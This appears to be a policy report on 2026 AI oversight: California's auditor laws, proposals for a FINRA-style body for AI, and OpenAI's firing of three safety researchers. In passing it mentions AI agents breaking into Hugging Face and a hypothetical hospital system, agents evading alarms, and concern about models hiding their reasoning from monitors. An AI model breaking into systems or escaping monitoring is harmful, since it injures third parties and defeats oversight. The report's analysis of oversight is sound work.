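Trump defended the accord by arguing that the companies would not let anything go wrong because their survival depended on it. The argument has some merit, since a similar fear led the nuclear utilities to accept INPO's inspections. But the AI companies already had this incentive in July, and it did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. An executive may want to avoid a disaster and still underestimate the chance of one, particularly when a rival is about to launch.

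The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense over time to turn the four layers into law. The 2023 commitments also anticipated legislation, but three years later Congress had not passed any. Some states have acted sooner, and California has begun by deciding who may call themselves an independent auditor.

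## California's approved verifiers and similar laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 lets the state approve some of them as Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Audits remain voluntary, and having one gives a developer only a slight advantage in court. Illinois goes further and requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit. Supporters of California's approach expect verifiers to compete on quality, while critics expect them to attract clients by being lenient. Although the two laws limit how much a lenient audit can protect a careless company, they do little to stop the company from buying one.

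### Registering as an auditor

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the main such law is SB 53, which requires the largest ones to publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework would therefore have to register, but a researcher who only tests a model for dangerous abilities probably would not. Audits under the White House accord are harder to classify, because a control that a company promised the president may or may not be in its framework.

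Registration is easy and requires no test of competence. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor lists the laws it audits against, describes its services in up to 500 words and supplies its operating procedure, from which it can remove trade secrets. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on independence ask more of auditors:

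- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie to the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate systems or controls that it designed or operated for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
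- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues had recommended a waiting period for this situation.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Large audit firms can therefore enter the market without changing their usual methods much. If the state decides an accountant has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates.

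### Approval as a verifier

Approval under SB 813 is voluntary for auditors. An applicant must show the Government Operations Agency that it has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and does not depend on the companies it assesses. It must also submit the benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to charge the developer a market rate as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

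California's agency must identify and consider existing safety standards instead of writing its own, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In July 2026 the bill still provided for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that went well beyond it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators removed the commission and its standards before passing the bill in August.

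They also changed what an audit covers. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether the AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final definition, the same as in AB 1405, refers to a company's internal controls. This moves the audit from certifying a product towards certifying a management system. Approved verifiers must be able to assess a model's risks, so they could also test the model, but a developer can ask for an audit of its internal controls alone.

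Each approved verifier reports once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company. The agency can suspend or end a verifier's approval for reasons including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

### A faster timetable

Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, he issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm over AI's potential for catastrophe after the recent break-ins by AI agents.

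| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| The state publishes its criteria for approving verifiers | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| The state sets up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop selling covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The date for the register is slightly uncertain. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives the December date. For about a year, then, auditors will be able to register but won't have to.

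Even on the faster timetable, California doesn't have to publish its criteria until months after the White House accord's signatories must engage their auditors.

### One developer's audit

Suppose that in 2028 a developer has promised in its published safety framework that staff will review every alarm from its agent-monitoring system within a day. It asks two approved verifiers for proposals. One wants eight weeks and a random sample of alarms from the whole company. The other would take three weeks and look only at products that customers already use. The developer may hire either, and neither law gives the state a say in the choice.

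Suppose the developer chooses the more thorough verifier. The verifier checks 200 randomly chosen alarms and finds that staff reviewed 170 within a day. The other 30 waited between two and five days, mostly over weekends. The developer refuses to hand over the logs of one unreleased model, and the verifier has no legal power to demand them.

The verifier gives its report to the developer. Under AB 1405, the report must describe the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest a remedy for each fault where appropriate. It must also explain whether the company followed its own safety rules and what the auditor could not examine, including any missing logs. The auditor keeps its records for ten years, but neither law requires anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

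The report recommends a weekend shift. The developer sets one up at one of its two offices and postpones the second office's shift until next year. Neither of the new laws requires it to add the second shift. The late reviews may have violated SB 53, but the state would have to find out about them before it could act.

One Sunday a group of the developer's agents breaks into a hospital's appointment system, and no alarm goes off until Tuesday. The hospital sues for negligence, and the developer offers the audit as evidence that it took care. Under SB 813, a company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says courts may count an audit in the company's favour. However, if the hospital's lawyers obtain the audit report, they can point out that the developer knew about its weekend delays and fixed only half the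 problem, so the report could easily do the developer more harm than good.

The shorter audit might have found no faults. But the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had excluded its internal agents, and an expert witness could tell the jury how little the verifier had examined. The legal benefit also does not depend on hiring an approved verifier, since the provision refers to the standard an audit follows, not who performs it.

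Later, the state discovers that the verifier had hidden another AI company's investment in it, and withdraws its approval. To remove the verifier from the register of auditors as well, the state has to give it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Neither law settles what happens to the reports the verifier has already issued. The hospital's lawyers would argue that those reports are now worthless, and the developer would have to defend the audit on its evidence. The developer could hire another verifier for the following year, or go without one.

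### Regulatory markets and opt-in certification

The idea of state-approved private verifiers goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail. Under their proposal, a government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets.

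The plan depends on the government being able to measure results. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes and see which private regulator's clients had the most. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might happen once or never, so a bad regulator could keep a perfect record for years, and the government would have to judge regulators by their methods instead.

In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies under government supervision would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing the models.

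Fathom, a non-profit, took the idea to legislators and sponsored SB 813. The final law provides for licensed private verifiers, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, but leaves out the requirement that companies use them, which was meant to make that plan work. It is voluntary, like Ball's scheme, but lacks the protection from lawsuits that was meant to persuade developers to join.

### The shrinking protection from lawsuits

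SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators replaced its contents with an AI scheme in 2025, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The verifiers had a different name then, and the state's attorney general would have chosen them. They could have certified an AI model and later withdrawn the certificate, and a certificate would have carried much more weight in court than an audit does now.

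The table tracks the changes. Its last two columns use invented figures to show how much the changes might matter to a developer facing a single $10 million claim that it would otherwise have a 50% chance of losing.

| Version | Effect on a lawsuit over injury or damage | Chance of losing | Expected saving |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First AI draft, 2025 | A certificate is a defence to liability | 0% | $5 million |
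| Next draft, 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise | 20% | $3 million |
| Draft of January 2026 | None | 50% | None |
| Final law | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case | 45% | $0.5 million |

On these figures, the first two versions would have covered the cost of even the deeper audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at $1 million or more. The final law would barely cover the lighter one, so a developer would need another reason, such as pressure from customers, to choose the deeper audit.

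The more generous versions of the bill would have rewarded a lenient certificate as much as a strict one, because a developer with a complete defence has no legal reason to pay for a better examination. Legislators removed much of the incentive to get an audit, but the final law favours careful audits over careless ones because an audit has to persuade a judge or jury.

### Illinois, other states and Congress

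An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in 2025 to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to adopt a safety framework and have a third party report every year on whether it is complying, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which reprints an Axios story. A developer in Illinois can't avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor, but it still writes the framework it is audited against. If the developer in the invented case had promised to review alarms within a week instead of a day, all 200 reviews would have been on time, and the auditor would have found no violation.

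A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would deal with that problem by requiring independent tests of the models themselves every four months. In September, Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI supported a narrower version. Both companies had endorsed the two California laws.

Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification, and Virginia to study it first. Both approaches are easier to reverse than a permanent scheme. The pilot could also produce evidence that California does not yet have, such as how often verifiers find faults that developers missed. Virginia's study will have little American experience to draw on until some verifiers have finished their work.

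In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, would create a Commerce Department regulator, with evaluations of frontier models and the power to block dangerous ones. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would give the federal government a power over models that no California official has, but like SB 813, it would not specify how safe a model has to be.

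### Competing on quality or on leniency

Supporters of approved verifiers expect competition to improve the verifiers. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that independent experts could adapt standards as the technology changed. For example, a verifier that found a better way to catch cooperating agents could offer it to every developer at once, while a legislature might take years to write it into law. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both bills, called them a thoughtful and durable framework.

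Critics reply that the developer is the customer and may prefer an easy examination. The audits in Gujarat became much more truthful when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, but in California the developer does both. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

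Independence is hard even for an assessor like METR, which takes no fees from developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR also relied on a model from the same family as the agents in the attack. SB 813 requires approved verifiers to disclose funding changes that bear on their independence. The law does not mention free credits, but the agency could treat them as funding.

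| Worry | What the two laws do about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier passes a developer in order to get paid | The fee may not depend on the result | The developer can choose someone else next time |
| A verifier uses weak methods | The state reviews its methods before approval and can withdraw the approval | No second team repeats a sample of its work |
| Customers cannot tell a strict verifier from a lenient one | Verifiers describe their methods and funding once a year | The findings stay with the developer |
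| A favourable report shields a careless company | An audit does not decide a lawsuit | The company can still use the report to reassure customers and investors |

Verifiers will compete on quality only if someone values a strict audit and can recognise one. A large customer or an insurer might refuse to deal with a developer without seeing the full report. If several did, strict verifiers would win business. However, developers will usually prefer to show a one-page summary, and the summary of a three-week audit can look the same as the summary of an eight-week one.

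California is also poorly placed to tell an easy audit from a rigorous one. It approves verifiers but does not routinely receive their reports, whereas the Gujarat regulator did receive audit reports. Under AB 1405, the state investigates a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, but a developer that paid for an easy audit and got one is unlikely to complain.

The fear that audits would shield developers from liability seems weaker now than in 2025. A plaintiff can attack a poor audit in court, and a developer that relied on one could look worse for it. But courts act only after someone has been harmed, and many cases settle before a jury hears about the audit.

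BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued in August 2026 that California should decide where independent verification was needed before creating a system for approving verifiers. It feared that customers and courts would expect a state-approved verifier even where another kind of check suited the risk better. It also complained that SB 813 did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent. The first objection is somewhat convincing for ordinary business tools, where an expensive audit might achieve little, but less so for frontier models after the break-ins of 2026. The state will also need time to find competent verifiers, whatever it later requires.

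### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, including verifiers who would work inside developers' laboratories. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Four outside experts, including Hadfield, advised on it.

The report's proposals would make verification compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could also order a developer to shut down a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

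These changes would fill several gaps in the September laws. A developer could no longer decline an audit or withhold a bad result, and the state could compare verifiers' findings to see which verifiers never found anything wrong. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation. In June, the company had already called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside evaluators who would publish their reviews.

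None of this binds anyone unless the legislature acts, and its members cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Newsom's term is also ending. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention compulsory audits.

The report also recommends that California consider having state officials assign verifiers to developers. This would come closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat, because verifiers would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. But it would also remove most of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark expected to drive improvement. The state would then need another way to encourage better methods, such as giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up when another team repeated the tests.

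## The securities industry's self-regulator as a model for AI

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that can fine them or bar them from the industry. Every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it, and a federal agency approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Critics accuse it of treating large firms leniently. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight. A body without that oversight would have trouble punishing anyone, because rivals who jointly penalise a competitor may break competition law.

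### How FINRA works

Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company can choose which stock exchange to list its shares on, but a brokerage has no alternative to FINRA. Expulsion therefore puts a brokerage out of business, whereas a chemical maker expelled from its trade association could keep making chemicals. Sokobin (2026) reports in *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* that FINRA had 3,184 member firms with 639,723 representatives at the end of 2025.

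FINRA writes the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has to approve them. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. This arrangement is called supervised self-regulation, meaning that an industry body governs its members under the authority of a public agency.

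FINRA and its subsidiaries spent $1.7 billion in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is more than 500 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue. Most of FINRA's money comes from members' fees. FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms it chose by risk and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations into particular concerns.

If FINRA's enforcement staff bring a formal case, they file a complaint and a panel of three hears it. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* explains that one of the three is a FINRA employee and the other two come mainly from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Many firms settle instead. FINRA publishes the penalties online, whereas INPO keeps its grades secret.

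The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which run to 2024, with the annual report for 2025. A barred person can no longer work for any member firm.

| Year | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled | Repayments to customers ordered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 269 | 386 | 1 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 | 7 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 | 5 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 | 4 | $24.0 million |
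| 2025 | 187 | 235 | 1 | $17.1 million |

### The case against Alpine Securities

Alpine Securities is a Salt Lake City firm that handles trades in the shares of very small companies. FINRA appears to have opened its case against the firm in 2019, judging by the case number. Alpine had begun charging customers $5,000 a month per account, and took cash and securities from the accounts to cover the fee. When FINRA announced its panel's decision in 2022, it said most of the customers did not know about the fee. The panel expelled the firm, ordered it to repay $2.3 million and told it to stop the practice.

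An appeal suspends the penalty, so Alpine stayed in business. In April 2023 FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, involving over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine challenged FINRA's authority in court. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not use the faster procedure to expel Alpine unless the SEC reviewed the decision first. FINRA changed its rules to allow that review.

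The ordinary appeal ended in March 2025, when FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025) upheld part of the panel's findings, including that Alpine had misused customers' assets and traded without permission. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025) reports that the council confirmed the expulsion but cut the repayment to about $802,000, and that the expulsion would take effect only if the SEC upheld it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's constitutional challenge, which left FINRA's structure intact for the time being.

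Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* calls the denial a significant victory for FINRA. In July, Alpine Securities (2025) asked the SEC to overturn the council's decision. The SEC had apparently not ruled by December 2026, about seven years after the case began.

In another contested case, a $100,000 fine on Cantone Research and Anthony Cantone became final on 22 February 2026, along with Cantone's one-year suspension, for leaving out important facts when selling a private investment (FINRA, *Disciplinary Actions April 2026*, 2026). The case number dates from 2013. Settled cases usually take much less time, but a firm that contests its case can delay its punishment for years.

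### Madoff, repeat offenders and the charge of leniency

FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud, one of the largest ever, collapsed in December 2008. FINRA pointed out that Madoff ran the fraud through an investment-advice business outside its jurisdiction. In 2009, a committee of its own board accepted that FINRA's authority was limited but concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC, the government backstop, also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings from an outsider. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the fraud collapsed.

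The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied more routine misconduct in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They found that about 7% of the brokers and advisers in FINRA's public records had a history of misconduct. This group was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. FINRA's records made the problem visible, but its penalties evidently did not keep many of these people out of the industry.

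FINRA later gained the power to label a high-risk firm "restricted". Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that it applied the label to no firms in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers judged that at least 13 deserved it. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules.

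The totals make Bennett's complaint plausible. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. That was about 0.01% of the industry's revenue of $776.8 billion. FINRA gave its members rebates worth about twice as much as the fines, because it aims to break even over time and trading had brought in more fees than expected. However, most firms had done nothing to warrant a fine, and for an individual broker, being barred from the industry is a far heavier penalty.

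FINRA's formal cases have become rarer. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 in 2025, down from 552 the year before and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). One of the law firm's partners attributed the fall partly to a rising stock market and partly to FINRA's efforts to resolve problems without a formal case. Another law firm found that cases against large broker-dealers fell by more than 30% in 2025, while those against small ones rose by 27%. It put the rise for small broker-dealers since 2020 at more than 90%, but FINRA told InvestmentNews that the increase was far more modest (*Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026).

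FINRA generally replies that formal cases leave out the many investigations it settles informally. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the decline, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the informal settlements are strict.

### The proposals for an AI version

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a similar self-regulator for AI in April 2026 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Thomas argues that developers skimp on safety because careful companies lose customers to careless ones, and that a rule binding every developer would remove this disadvantage. Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency, give the Frontier Model Forum new legal powers to act as the self-regulator, and require developers above a certain size to join it.

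In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue. Thomas, posting as Mark, shared a shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and asked for suggestions because many governance details were still unspecified.

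Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed in July that developers start by voluntarily submitting their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The new body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not tune their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

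Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory.

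The White House drafted an order to create a body with public and private members. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

The three companies tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The body does not appear to have started work by early December.

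| | FINRA | Thomas's proposal | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Every brokerage dealing with the public | Every developer above a set size | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer | Not settled |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A new agency | A federal body, not specified | None |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | A ban on operating | No release in the United States | Not announced |

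Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products. The first round of assessments would probably not include Meta's models.

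### Competition law and joint punishment

Any company may refuse to deal with a rival it considers unsafe. But if several competitors agree to refuse, American courts may treat the agreement as a group boycott, which can be illegal even when the motive is good.

In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange had broken competition law by telling its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas dealer who was not a member. The exchange would not tell Silver why, and he had no chance to answer its concerns. The SEC already supervised the exchange but had no power to review that decision.

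Some expulsions are legal. In 1985 the Supreme Court refused to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply shop as automatically illegal unless the shop showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

An AI standards body could easily cross that line. Suppose its members agreed not to sell computing power to any developer that failed its tests. Google rents out computing power on a huge scale, so a small developer could argue that its competitors had shut it out of the market. It would be safer for the members to publish the test results and let each customer decide, but this would be a much weaker penalty than expulsion from FINRA.

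OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September 2026 that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amodei, who also wanted developers to coordinate on standards and slow down, asked for a narrow waiver. The two positions are compatible, because discussing safety is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to delay products. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

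Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By September lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg source cited by Asianet Newsable. As described, the exemption would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum already does, but not a joint decision to fine a developer, exclude it or slow it down.

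Thomas's proposal deals with the problem by having Congress create the system and giving an agency the final say over rules and penalties. The planned Standards Authority has neither safeguard. It could copy FINRA's standards and examinations fairly easily, but the penalties depend on the government role that the companies have left out.

### Thousands of brokers and a handful of developers

FINRA can expel a brokerage without much effect on its own budget or on the market. It has 3,184 members, so each makes up about 0.03% of the membership, although large firms pay far more than small ones. If six AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide 17% of the body's income, which is more than other fields consider safe for an auditor to earn from one client. The body would have to take a developer's threat to leave seriously.

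Thomas argues that a supervising agency could watch a dozen developers more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokerages, so a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide. This is a good argument for an agency willing to intervene, but it does little to support a body that the same dozen companies run by themselves.

The harder difference to overcome is that violations are more difficult to identify in AI than in securities. Alpine's $5,000 fee appeared in its customers' accounts, and a panel could compare it with what other firms charged. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model is too dangerous to release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models become too capable for existing tests, published results often omit the uncertainty, and a certificate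 can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the system.

Suppose a body bars any model that can complete at least half of a large set of dangerous tasks, and a model completes 46 out of a random sample of 100. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be above or below the limit. The body would need a sample of about 600 tasks to be reasonably confident that a model scoring 46% was below the limit. Even then, developers could disagree about whether half was the right limit, or whether the tasks resembled anything a criminal would do.

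Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. They would also bar the industry from funding whoever defines "safe". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but only if they also guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. Outside institutions would carry out the tests. These rules would make the body more independent than FINRA, but someone outside the industry would have to pay for the standards.

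FINRA's process would also be too slow for AI. A brokerage can go on trading for years while it appeals, and FINRA can order it to repay its customers afterwards. A developer could release and replace several models in that time, and repayment could not undo a catastrophe. An AI body would need the power to stop a release at once, before any appeal. The Alpine ruling suggests that a government agency might need to review a private body's order first, at least if the order would put the developer out of business.

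The main AI bills in Congress in early December 2026 were closer to Amodei's plan than to FINRA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two newer bills would create the same kind of regulator as Trahan's FRONTIER Act would, and that one of them, Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require the regulator's approval before a release. Such a regulator could still leave much of the testing to a body that developers paid for, as the SEC leaves the daily supervision of brokers to FINRA. It could step in when that body hesitated to act against one of its members.

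## Complaints by employees and outsiders

Employees and outsiders revealed failings at OpenAI in 2026 that no rival or certifier had made public. But complaining is risky and often produces no visible result. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why. California's AI safety law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to their managers or to the state, but it does not cover what they tell an outside assessor such as METR. Outsiders can point out a broken promise, as the Midas Project tried to do in February, but they cannot make a company produce evidence. California's attorney general can demand evidence, and sued OpenAI in November.

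### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during its own investigation.

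The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

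Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and METR had brought him in to help read the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and the three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment on the dismissals.

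According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three fired employees broke its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

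Each of the researchers describes a different explanation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of the way he communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first.
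- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, she says, and she reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

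The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, so the dispute is over how he did it. Disappearing messages on an unapproved app would worry most employers during a leak inquiry, but they don't prove a leak, and Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages may also have contained evidence for either side. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, though mostly critical, accepts that OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish its case. The company could still give the researchers a specific written explanation.

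Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). No reply appears to be public.

### Whether staff will still speak up

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that if behaviour that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed.

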